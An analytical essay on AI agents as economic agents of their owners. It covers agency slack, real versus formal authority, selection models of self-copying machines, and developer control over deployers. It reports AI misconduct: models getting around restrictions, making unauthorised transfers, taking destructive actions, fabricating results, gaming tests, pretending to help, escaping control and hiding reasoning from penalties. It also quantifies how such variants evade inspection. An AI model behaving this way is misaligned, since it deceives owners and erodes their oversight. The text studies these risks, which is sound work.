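AI has increased the amount of work done in programming, where firms adopted it early. A 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that pull requests (proposed changes to a program) were at 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their research. One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for users. A firm whose agents write nearly three times as much code may therefore have little more to sell.

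McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion are scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings stayed at 37%. That share includes firms with effects of any size, so it could hide large gains at a few firms, and economic selection depends on such differences between firms.

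These figures do not show whether firms that delegate more to AI agents grow faster or survive longer. Even a survey that found faster growth among heavy users would not show that agents caused the growth, because growing firms have more money to spend on agents. Researchers would need to follow similar firms that delegated different amounts of work, and measure growth directly, since profit has been a weak indicator of growth among French manufacturers.

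Older pricing software offers some evidence about what happens when real firms delegate a decision. Hadfield and Koh cite German petrol stations, which began adopting algorithmic pricing in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both used the software. Drivers then paid more, but neither owner necessarily gained an advantage over the other.

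## How far an agent's own dispositions affect what its owner gets

An agent that did exactly what its owner wanted, even in matters the owner had never considered, would be a tool. Some owners' wealth would still grow faster than others', but only the owners' aims would spread. Real agents have some leeway, so their own dispositions affect how some of their owner's money is spent. If those dispositions persist as the owner's wealth grows, they spread too.

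### One agent's accounts

Suppose a hotel company has $1.25 billion of capital and an AI agent that handles buying, staffing and expansion. If the hotels return 8%, the agent earns $100 million a year. All of it legally belongs to the owner, who wants to reinvest half and pay out the rest. If slack covers a tenth of the income, the owner directs $90 million and the agent's dispositions determine where the other $10 million goes. A wasteful agent might buy more computing time than its work needs. An expansionist one might open more hotels.

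| | No slack | 10% slack, wasteful agent | 10% slack, expansionist agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income earned | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Income the owner directs | $100 million | $90 million | $90 million |
| Income spent as the agent is disposed to spend it | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total reinvested | $50 million | $45 million | $55 million |
| Growth of the owner's capital | 4.0% | 3.6% | 4.4% |

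The owner's growth rate is

return × [(1 − slack) × fraction the owner reinvests + slack × fraction the agent reinvests]

The wasteful agent makes its owner fall behind, so economic selection works against it. The expansionist agent leaves its owner $5 million less to pay out each year but makes the company grow faster, so its disposition spreads. This holds as long as its extra hotels are worth more than half of what they cost, because the owner would have reinvested only half of the money. At an 8% return, the company would take about 180 years to double its wealth relative to a company with no slack, compared with about 25 years at an 80% return.

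An owner would not see any of this in ordinary accounts, since the company owns the extra hotels too. The owner also has little reason to investigate an agent when the business is growing faster than planned.

### Why owners tolerate some slack

Economists say there is an agency problem when a principal gets an agent to act on its behalf but can't fully see or control what the agent does. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide the resulting costs into three parts. The principal pays for monitoring. The agent may pay for bonding, which means guaranteeing its good conduct or promising compensation. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

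Beyond some point, additional monitoring costs more than it saves. Suppose the hotel agent would waste $10 million a year if nobody checked it, and each $1 million spent on monitoring halves the remaining waste. The owner should spend $3 million and accept $1.25 million of waste, because a fourth million would save only $625,000. A rival that tried to eliminate all waste would grow more slowly, so competition among owners reduces this waste but doesn't eliminate it.

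Jensen and Meckling also consider a manager who owns 95% of a company. Each dollar of company money spent on perks costs the manager only 95 cents, so the manager spends more on them than a sole owner would. The incentive to overspend grows as the manager's stake shrinks, and an AI agent that cannot own anything has no stake.

Companies often give human managers shares to bring their interests closer to the owners'. A ban on AI agents owning property rules this out, and also stops an agent from posting a bond from its own funds. Owners have to rely on training, instructions and checks instead, although a developer could still promise to compensate customers for an agent's misconduct. Owners do have an advantage over employers, because training can change what an agent is disposed to do.

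Agency costs arise at every level of an organisation, because managers cannot perfectly control their subordinates. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI agents that give work to other AI agents. If money passes through three layers of agents and each layer diverts 5% of what it receives, about 86% of the total is spent as the owner directed.

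### Who decides in practice

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who has not studied the options might choose something worse. If their aims are not too far apart, the boss therefore approves the better-informed subordinate's proposal, and the subordinate has real authority.

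In a simple version of their model, the hotel company's managers understand 10% of its investment decisions and make those themselves. The agent understands 90% of all decisions, including 90% of those the managers don't understand. The managers therefore approve the agent's proposal in another 81% of decisions, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to act. If the agent's favourite project is best for the owner four times out of five and worthless to the owner otherwise, the managers approve proposals that put the agent's dispositions ahead of the owner's interests in about 16% of all decisions.

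Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency increase subordinates' real authority. An owner who doubles the number of hotels without hiring more people to review decisions might understand only 5% of those decisions instead of 10%. Owners who expand quickly by delegating may therefore also direct the smallest share of their companies' decisions.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies these theories to companies that rent AI models for advice. A model that selects which options managers see, and how to present them, can acquire real authority even if the managers still make the final decision. Park calls renting such a model "stacked delegation", because the company delegates to a model whose limits the developer has already set.

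To measure those limits, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is rising but still below the legal limit, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the contamination or stop to find the source. Park gave each model each dilemma 50 times in neutral terms and another 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

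| Model | Dilemmas in which it favoured caution under neutral wording | How often pressure reversed that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before its final training | 10 of 20 | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after its final training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

The two Llama models differ only in the training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and respect certain values, so this training accounts for the change. But Park's test does not show that companies are powerless. The crisis version warned of likely bankruptcy and asked what the company should do, but did not order the model to cut costs, which might have worked better.

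The dispositions in Park's experiment favour caution, so they would often slow an owner's growth. The developer put them there on purpose, so a model can behave as its developer intended and still not do what its deployer wants. Deployers can also choose among developers. In dilemmas about the welfare of outsiders, pressure reversed GPT-5-mini's preference in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 11%. If caution towards outsiders costs money, owners who rent the more flexible model may grow faster, and the caution will become less common even if no developer removes it.

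### Whether abler agents take more

Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people could lose influence while still getting richer. He reasons that AI systems are easier to train on goals people can measure, such as wealth on paper, than on goals that are hard to measure, such as effective control over resources. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they are succeeding. In the hotel company's accounts, income earned would keep rising, and the owner would wrongly believe that the income it directs was rising too.

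Christiano is also worried about AI systems that seek influence. Doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so such a system could score as highly as one that wanted to do its job. Once in use, it might make money for its owner and give sensible advice for years. If people gave more responsibility to systems that seemed helpful, seeming helpful would become the best way to gain power. Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems like this. He has some hope because developers modify models gradually, so a model might acquire good aims before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

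He expects the process to become hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined companies delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that did not want people to undo the change.

Robin Hanson replies in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists' large literature on agency problems does not support this fear. An agency rent is the extra pay an agent can earn because the principal cannot see everything it knows and does. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when more is hidden, when results are noisier, when an agent is hard to replace and when agents can coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents make the problems worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in those models are still modest.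 Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old monarch, who would probably do better by choosing capable advisers.

Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in line with the activity. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his story needed anything more than that. He said that it did not, and that ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively richer, much as China's growth has made it a stronger competitor to the United States while making Americans better off. People would lose in relative terms, but in absolute terms only if there were a conflict.

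Carlier and Davidson conclude that the literature provides little evidence either way. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take and that courts will enforce contracts. Results change easily with the details of the task. Rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and opaque, which suggests that more capable agents could take more. But competition between agents reduces rents, and developers can copy AI agents much more easily than employers can train new workers.

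Both men can be right in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the hotel company's agent comes to understand every decision instead of 90% of them, and its aims stay the same, the owner's expected gain rises from about 75% to 82% of the best possible, so Hanson's young monarch should hire it. But the agent's dispositions also override the owner's interests more often, in 18% of decisions instead of 16%.

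When agents divert a constant share of income, the danger depends on whether they accumulate what they divert. If they divert 5% and income doubles from $100 million to $200 million, the amount they divert rises from $5 million to $10 million, but the owner still directs 95%. The agents' share grows only if they keep control of what they diverted earlier and add to it, as people do when they save.

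### The aristocracy's lost position

Beren Millidge's forecast of a shrinking human share assumes that AI systems can save in this way. He compares today's owners of capital with the landed aristocracy, which held almost all the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. That capital was not enough for the aristocrats to dominate the industrial economy too. Within 100 to 200 years, they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence.

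Part of Beren's explanation is that capital changed its form. Factories, mines and railways could earn more than land and multiply faster. An industrialist might borrow a little to buy one factory and then buy more with the profits, so landowners who wanted to invest had no opening. Landowners also couldn't set rents accurately for industry. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all the surplus from a tenant farmer. But the landlord didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.

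An index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company, may not protect a modern investor from this. Beren argues that such funds own today's established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. A pension fund can reach some start-ups through venture capital, but middlemen take a cut at each step, and founders who need little outside money keep most of their shares. Investors also have little control over the managers of the companies they own, who know more about the business and care more about each decision. Beren thinks ownership often protects investors only from the worst abuses, and that fast, well-coordinated AI managers would leave them with even less control.

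If newcomers take a fixed fraction of wealth in each round of reinvestment, the original owners' share after *n* rounds is

(1 − leak)ⁿ

A leak of 5% halves it in about 14 rounds, compared with 69 at Beren's 1%. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, faster growth makes rounds shorter. Fourteen rounds last 280 years if the economy doubles every 20 years and 14 years if it doubles annually.

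But the industrialists were working for themselves. If they had all been devoted to making the landowners rich, new industries would have strengthened the aristocracy, no matter who understood those industries best. The comparison therefore applies to AI agents only to the extent that they have slack to pursue goals other than their owners'.

### Leaks without property

The industrialists could also own their factories, and a strict ban would prevent AI agents from doing the same. Much of Beren's argument would then describe changes among human owners. New forms of capital could still ruin people who held the old ones, and index funds could still miss the best start-ups, but the winners would be other people and firms. An owner would not face the landlord's pricing problem with its own agent, since it takes all the agent's earnings and never has to set a rent. Only the gap in control between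 owners and managers would remain in full.

Agents could still divert several kinds of resources through that gap, including computing time. Carlier and Davidson suggest that an AI agent's rent could be extra computing power that it uses for its own purposes. The money spent on this computing power is normally gone afterwards, and the next year's budget may be smaller.

An agent could also sign contracts that suit its dispositions, for example with suppliers that use the same model or on terms that make the agent hard to replace. The supplier's owner can save the profits, so the benefit may compound for that owner rather than the agent. Owners who sell what agents prefer to buy would grow richer relative to other owners.

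A human ally could be an agent's closest substitute for owning property. Someone who grew rich through an agent's decisions could set up a company, run it as the agent would want, and have it save and invest for decades. But the arrangement would depend on the ally's goodwill, because an agent that cannot make contracts cannot enforce a promise in court.

Agents can even accumulate influence over assets that never leave the owner's books. Say that each year 1% of the capital the owner directs slips into uses that follow the agent's dispositions, and that audits bring back a fixed fraction of whatever has slipped so far. If both parts of the capital grow equally fast, the agent's part eventually settles at

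leak / (leak + fraction brought back)

If audits recover 10% a year, the agent ends up directing about 9% of the capital. With a 5% leak and the same audits, it directs a third. If the owner reconsiders every budget from scratch each year, the agent's share stays near 1%. If nobody recovers anything, the share the owner directs halves in 69 years, as in Beren's calculation, although the owner still holds legal title to everything. In some formal models, this kind of slack lets machines multiply even though people own all of them.

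### How large the slack is

The best public evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before release. Developers write these cards about their own products and mostly report misconduct and errors, so the cards measure slack only indirectly.

According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and making unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%. A company that received ten million responses a day could still see up to 1,000 evaded restrictions and 20 unauthorised transfers daily. In coding tests where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, it took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

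If an owner lost 0.01% of its wealth in each round, its share would take about 6,900 rounds to halve. But the share of responses that contain lapses doesn't measure the share of money lost, because one bad transfer could cost more than a million harmless replies could earn. It also excludes any lapses that monitoring misses. In studies that measured spending directly, some older and smaller models did far worse, including those that overspent in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulated sales.

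Lapses also occur in ordinary work. Anthropic describes five cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 fell short of human researchers. It ignored a correction in three of them, fabricated something in two and skipped an easy check in two. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such lapses happen, but checking thousands of reports for each kind would be expensive for an owner.

Newer models do not clearly have less slack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the danger that it would act against people's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, reports no new concerning properties. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for controlling them.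 A model that lapses less often than its predecessor can still be riskier if people trust it with more or find its lapses harder to detect.

These tests would also miss the kind of slack that selection among owners is most likely to favour. If the hotel company's owner says only "grow the business", an agent can open hotels sooner than the owner would have chosen without breaking a rule, hiding anything or ignoring a correction.

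## Models in which owned machines still evolve

An agent that opens a few hotels too soon costs its owner little. A small flaw like this matters more when machines build other machines and pass it on to them. Economists have built formal models of such economies, but disagree about whether ordinary market forces would correct the problem.

### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which consumers own the firms and the electricity, and the firms own all the machines. Machines can make consumer goods or new machines, and they wear out after one round of production. A machine's software determines how many new machines it makes before it switches to consumer goods, and each new machine gets a copy of that software. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug one, but they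 cannot rewrite its software. The blog Marginal Revolution published the abstract of an earlier version under the same title in October 2023.

Suppose, for example, that the electricity supply is fixed and *H* million machines produce 9*H* / (*H* + 1) million units a round. Two million machines then produce 6 million units, or three each. Two million units replace the worn-out machines, and people get the other 4 million as consumer goods, the most this economy can supply. If every unit sells for $1 and each machine uses $2 of electricity a round, its owner spends $3, including $1 for the machine, and earns $3.

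Now an error in copying the software produces a machine that makes 1.02 new machines and 1.98 consumer goods. This machine is self-promoting, meaning that it steers production towards more machines of its own kind. Its owner still earns $3 and has no reason to object, but the next round starts with 2% more such machines.

Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a few slightly altered machines cannot outgrow the rest. They prove that if buyers cannot tell machines apart, people consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium. With the numbers above, there would be 8 million machines, each with only enough electricity to make one unit, its own replacement. A machine that set aside any output for people would fail to replace itself and die out. Electricity and machines would both be worthless, because more of either would only produce more machines.

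The takeover could be slow. A simple calculation, which is not from Ely and Szentes, shows what it would take to prevent it. A variant that multiplies 2% faster per round than sound machines goes from 0.1% to half of all machines in

ln 999 / ln 1.02 ≈ 349 rounds

Variants with a 2% advantage stop spreading if inspectors find and remove just under 2% of them each round, because 1.02 × 0.9804 is about 1. Removing 1% only delays the takeover to about 708 rounds. Variants with a 10% advantage would keep spreading unless inspectors removed about 9%. Monitoring can therefore stop the spread without catching most of the variants, as long as it removes enough each round to offset their advantage.

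### Why prices do not stop them

Prices could replace the inspectors if buyers could read the software. Suppose buyers refuse to pay anything for a self-promoting machine. An owner who runs one as usual can sell only the 1.98 consumer goods it makes, for $1.98, which does not cover the $2 electricity bill. The owner switches it off, and the variant disappears.

Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Ely and Szentes also find an equilibrium in which buyers can read the software perfectly but still pay $1 for every machine, because all machines earn the same. Self-promoting machines then spread as easily as if buyers could not read the software, since recognising them does not stop them unless buyers also pay less for them.

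In the case Ely and Szentes consider most realistic, a buyer sees an imperfect reading of how many new machines the seller's machine made. Readings for sound machines also vary a little around one, so buyers have grounds to reject a machine only if its reading is too high for any sound machine. Even if buyers destroyed every machine they rejected, a variant would multiply each round by

copies it makes × chance that the reading looks normal

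Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1 either way, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1.

| Variant's advantage per round | Chance of an abnormal reading | Growth after removals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |

Cutting a variant's advantage to a tenth cuts its chance of being detected to a hundredth. So however precise the readings are, some variant always has an advantage small enough to get past them. Ely and Szentes prove that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium is the one without consumption.

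This result depends on errors becoming gradually rarer as they approach the maximum size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely and none were larger, a variant with a 1% advantage would give an abnormal reading 5% of the time and die out. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly variants spread. With the errors in the table, the fastest-spreading variant takes about 1,400 rounds to go from 0.1% to half of all machines. If readings were off by at most 0.01, it would take about 138,000 rounds. An inspector who kept records of a whole line of machines could average out the errors long before then, but buyers in the model see one reading for each machine. The model also doesn't include a government that might step in as consumption fell.

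The most important assumption for ownership is that firms control a machine's electricity but not the software it passes on. A company could stop the evolution by installing approved software on every new machine, and *The Selfish Machine* bases its domestication argument on this kind of control. But Ely and Szentes use self-copying to represent, in simplified form, AI systems that help to make other AI systems. An owner who approves a new model may not know what it has inherited from the old one.

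### Machines that need people to restore them

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when natural selection would produce this kindness. They consider lineages of AI agents, where agents in the same lineage share a model or a training method. An agent can put everything it earns into running more copies, or give up part of it to provide a service to people. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a corrupted model or a power shortage, disables all the agents at once, and people choose which ones to restore.

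Suppose such a failure occurs in 2% of training cycles, and helping people reduces an agent's growth by 10%. After a failure, people restore all the helpful agents and no others, and no lineage can restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears. If a fifth of a lineage's agents help, it grows 2% less in normal cycles but keeps that fifth after a failure. Lo and Zhao show that this mixture has the highest long-run growth, because helping protects the lineage from losing everything.

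With less favourable assumptions, the share of helpful agents that selection favours is

*p* / *c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *k*) / (2*s* − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure, *c* is the cost of helping and *s* is the accuracy of people's targeting, meaning how often they restore a helpful agent and refuse an unhelpful one. The last term, *k*, is the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of people's ability to restore it.

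The formula gives a threshold for accuracy and another for independence. In the example, if a lineage cannot restore itself at all, selection favours helping only if people judge agents correctly more than 85.5% of the time. Even if people judge perfectly, helping disappears once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. At 95% accuracy, that limit drops to about 13%.

If helpful agents make people richer and people then build more computers for every lineage, the unhelpful lineages gain just as much without giving anything up to help. Targeted rewards work better. Selection favours lineages in which every agent helps if people also give extra resources in normal cycles to the agents they judge helpful. When those judgements are 95% accurate, the extra resources must be worth at least 11.1% of an agent's usual growth.

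Lineages can become independent in two ways. First, they may invest in their own backup systems. The switch is abrupt because selection favours spending nothing on help once a dollar spent on backups yields more recovery than a dollar spent on helping. Second, the population may grow while engineers can still restore only a fixed number of agents after each failure. Each agent's chance of human rescue then shrinks, and even a weak ability to recover alone becomes relatively more important.

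People may also stop targeting. Finding out which agents helped takes effort, and people who make no effort may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao model people who target carefully and people who restore agents at random, and assume that both groups pass their habits on to their descendants. When everyone shares the benefits equally, the extra effort puts careful people at a disadvantage. They gradually die out, and helpful AI disappears with them. When careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, targeting can last, but only if enough people already do it to make the agents helpful. Selection between human families would take many generations, but companies could learn much faster to leave the checking to others.

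### Penalties that favour pretence

People can also limit the number of copies of agents they judge unhelpful. In an example from Lo and Zhao, evaluators misjudge 10% of helpful agents and 10% of openly unhelpful ones. Helping reduces an agent's growth by 10%, pretending to help in a way that always fools the evaluators reduces it by 15%, and copying itself outside human control reduces it by 20%. The table shows how fast each type multiplies compared with an unhelpful agent that nobody penalises.

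| Penalty | Openly unhelpful | Helpful | Pretends to help | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A 10% penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. At 90%, evaluators harm the helpful agents they misjudge so much that the pretenders grow faster. Helpful agents do best only when the penalty is between about 12.3% and 55.6%.

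The accuracy of evaluation matters as much as the size of the penalty. In this example, no penalty would be too strong if there were half as many errors, but with three times as many, no penalty, however large, would favour helpful agents. Lo and Zhao cite research showing something similar in training, where developers strongly penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

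Even real helpfulness may not last after people lift the restrictions. If people then restore agents at random and helping puts an agent at a 5% disadvantage in each training cycle, the number of fully helpful agents relative to unhelpful ones falls by about 92% in fifty cycles. If people still choose which agents to restore, the decline may be too slow to notice. In three of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the helpful share averaged at least 87% during the first fifty cycles, although it was heading for between 20% and 48%. A regulator who looked only at the early cycles might conclude that the restrictions were no longer necessary.

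Some help from agents may also not be enough for people to flourish. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful agents make the human population grow, that unhelpful ones make it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as agents multiply. In one set of simulations, where people's ability to restore agents grew with the human population, people prevailed in 52% of 1,000 runs, depending on when the failures came. In two runs that started identically, people declined after one early failure but flourished after five, because the frequent failures held back the agents while the human population was still growing.

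Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. The insurance effect requires the agents in a lineage to make separate choices. If they all made the same choice at once, selection would generally favour either always helping or never helping. Lo and Zhao also leave out selection by the companies that develop and deploy agents, so the people in their model are not quite owners.

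### When scarcity disciplines agents

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies agents whose aims do not evolve. In its model, firms own their AI capacity, but an agent decides how to divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent values both its firm's profit and its test score. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity, a simple form of the agency problem.

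Prices restrain the agents because useful work becomes scarcer and more profitable when they divert capacity from it. In one of Pinter's examples, if agents throughout the economy diverted half of their capacity, output would fall by 13%, but the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity would rise by 74%. It would rise by 59% even if wages did not change. The rest of the increase comes from cheaper labour, because firms with less useful AI want fewer workers and wages fall. Workers therefore bear part of the cost of restraining the agents. The higher profit gives an agent that cares about profit more reason to return to useful work, but it would not affect an agent that cared only about its test score.

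Pinter also models an economy over time. A shared loss destroys 20% of income, which leaves firms with 20% less AI capacity in the next period. Useful capacity is then scarcer, so agents divert less, and the chance of another shared loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97% per period. The risk rises again as firms rebuild.

A high risk of loss can also make agents behave worse. Pinter assumes that diversion anywhere raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms, as when one company's agent damages systems that others rely on. The loss reduces profits but not test scores, so an agent that expects such a loss gains less from useful work. Agents may therefore divert more when they expect more diversion, so both low and high diversion can be self-sustaining. One example, in which a shared loss destroys 99% of output, has equilibria with about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity diverted.

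Private owners do not fully correct for this. When a firm installs more AI capacity, it considers its own exposure to a shared loss but not how its agent raises the risk for others. It also ignores how expansion by all firms pushes up wages and makes useful work less rewarding. In one example, each firm installs 1 unit of capacity, though about 0.86 would be best for people. The opposite can happen in an economy with two industries. If device makers expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which may draw software agents back to useful work. A charge on AI capacity could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

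Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. More checking does not always make people better off, because useful production expands, wages rise, and agents lose some of their incentive to do useful work. Pinter finds a clearer gain when firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checking. Useful output hardly changes at first, while diversion and the risk of a shared loss fall.

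One large provider might control the agents that many firms rent. Diversion would endanger all of its clients' profits, which gives the provider a reason to favour useful work. But diversion would also lower the wages those clients pay, which gives it a reason to favour diversion. Either effect can be stronger, so common control does not reliably improve the agents' behaviour.

To roughly estimate the size of the problem, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible figures. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a shared loss is 0.1% to 1.3%, and that only one equilibrium is possible. Two of their more pessimistic scenarios imply yearly chances of about 68% and 83%. These results rest on AI models' guesses about how AI agents misbehave, so they illustrate Pinter's model better than they measure the danger.

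### What ownership does in these economies

In both Ely and Szentes's economy and Pinter's, firms own every machine and people receive all the profits, but ownership alone does not restrain the machines. Pinter's agents hold back because they care about profit themselves. Ely and Szentes's machines follow their software regardless of what their owners earn, so a firm has to recognise a bad machine before it can cut off that machine's electricity.

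A ban on AI property would help with one of Lo and Zhao's conditions. An agent that cannot buy its own backup systems depends on its owner to restart it, and real owners have stopped agents that misbehaved. But downtime is expensive, so many owners would pay for systems that restart every agent automatically. In Lo and Zhao's model, restarting helpful and unhelpful agents alike removes the advantage of helping, just as letting agents restart themselves does. Owners who do choose which agents to restart will probably choose the ones that made money, regardless of how those agents treated others.

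Owners may also have too little reason to make the checks these economies need. In the invented example of Ely and Szentes's economy, a self-promoting machine earns its owner the same $3 as a sound one, so a firm that paid to inspect its machines would earn less than rivals that did not, even though its inspections would protect everyone's supply of consumer goods. Lo and Zhao find the same problem among people who target restoration. In Pinter's model, a firm gains from checking its own agent, so it may check enough to protect its profits but still run more agents than is safe for everyone else.

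None of these models includes an owner who wants growth for its own sake. Transparency works in Ely and Szentes's economy because buyers pay less for machines that make too few consumer goods. A firm that mainly wanted to own more machines might pay extra for these machines, and perfect information about the software would help it find them.

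## Who can stop, change or withdraw an owned agent

If a hotel company thinks its AI agent is expanding too fast, it can cut the agent's budget, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. But if the company rents the underlying model, only the developer can retrain that model, and the developer can also withdraw it even if the company wants to keep using it. The firm that legally owns an agent's earnings may therefore not have final control over the agent.

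### Who decides when a contract has a gap

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart define the owner of an asset as whoever has residual control over it. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, for example, the owner of the presses decides whether there will be one.

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and John Moore describe this control as the power to keep others from using the asset. A firm that owns its machines can dismiss a bad worker and keep the machines. If it buys the same work from a supplier, it loses both the worker and the machines when the two stop working together. Similarly, a company with its own copy of a model's weights can replace the engineers who maintain the model, but a company that rents the model loses both the engineers and the model if it breaks with the developer.

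Suppose the hotel company could bring in an extra $10 million by spending $6 million to rebuild its booking and staffing systems around a rented model. Once the company has spent the money, the developer can threaten to withdraw the model unless it gets a higher fee. If they split the $10 million equally, the company gets $5 million, which is less than it spent. If it foresees this, it won't rebuild. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

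If the company had its own copy of the weights, it would keep the whole $10 million and go ahead. It would also go ahead if it could keep $7 million of the gain after switching to another developer's model, because the two sides would then have only $3 million to bargain over and the company could expect about $8.5 million.

Handing the weights to the deployer can create the opposite problem, because the developer then has less reason to make the model better at running hotels. In Grossman and Hart's theory, control should go to the side whose investment matters more. Economic selection also depends on who gets the gains. A developer that can take half of what every customer earns from its agents profits no matter which customer outcompetes the others.

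### Developers, deployers, users and platforms

| Party | What it can do alone | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain, restrict or withdraw a model for all its customers | Customers moving to another developer, or people running weights it has already published |
| Deployer | Set tasks, budgets and permissions, and stop its own agents | The developer changing or withdrawing a rented model |
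| User | Refuse to give the agent a task, or leave for another service | The deployer or developer changing the agent |
| Online platform where the agent works | Block the agent's access | Users and agent providers looking for workarounds |

The developer's decisions affect the most agents. If 10,000 companies use a model that tends to expand businesses too fast, a company that drops it changes only its own behaviour, while the developer can retrain the model and remove the tendency from all of them. A single update could undo years of selection among deployers, or spread a new fault just as widely. However, the developer cannot recall copies of the model once it has published the weights.

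Platforms matter because many agents work inside somebody's account on a website. *Delegation Rights* models a user, an agent provider and a platform that each invest money before knowing how they will share the gains. If the platform can ban automated use whenever it likes, the user and the provider invest too little, for the same reason that the hotel company doesn't rebuild. Giving users a protected right to send agents reduces this problem, but the provider then spends too little on safety because other people bear part of the harm its agents cause.

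The paper proposes certification as a compromise. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could block one that failed to meet standards for security, privacy and record-keeping, or that sent more requests than allowed. Users could withdraw their agent's authority at any time. In the paper's simulations, certification wastes less than either alternative, but the simulations illustrate the model and don't estimate the effects on any real platform.

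A platform may also block agents for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, an agent that books the cheapest room without looking at advertisements costs a travel site money. Giving more parties the power to stop an agent therefore doesn't guarantee that one of them will stop it when it harms the public.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute over Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, tested how much power a developer has over a deployer. Cursor let programmers choose among models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owned the AI developer xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor.

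OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed hands. OpenAI cited the record of Musk's other companies and didn't accuse Cursor of doing anything wrong. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI was therefore partly using its control over a deployer to keep a rival developer from copying what OpenAI's models had learned.

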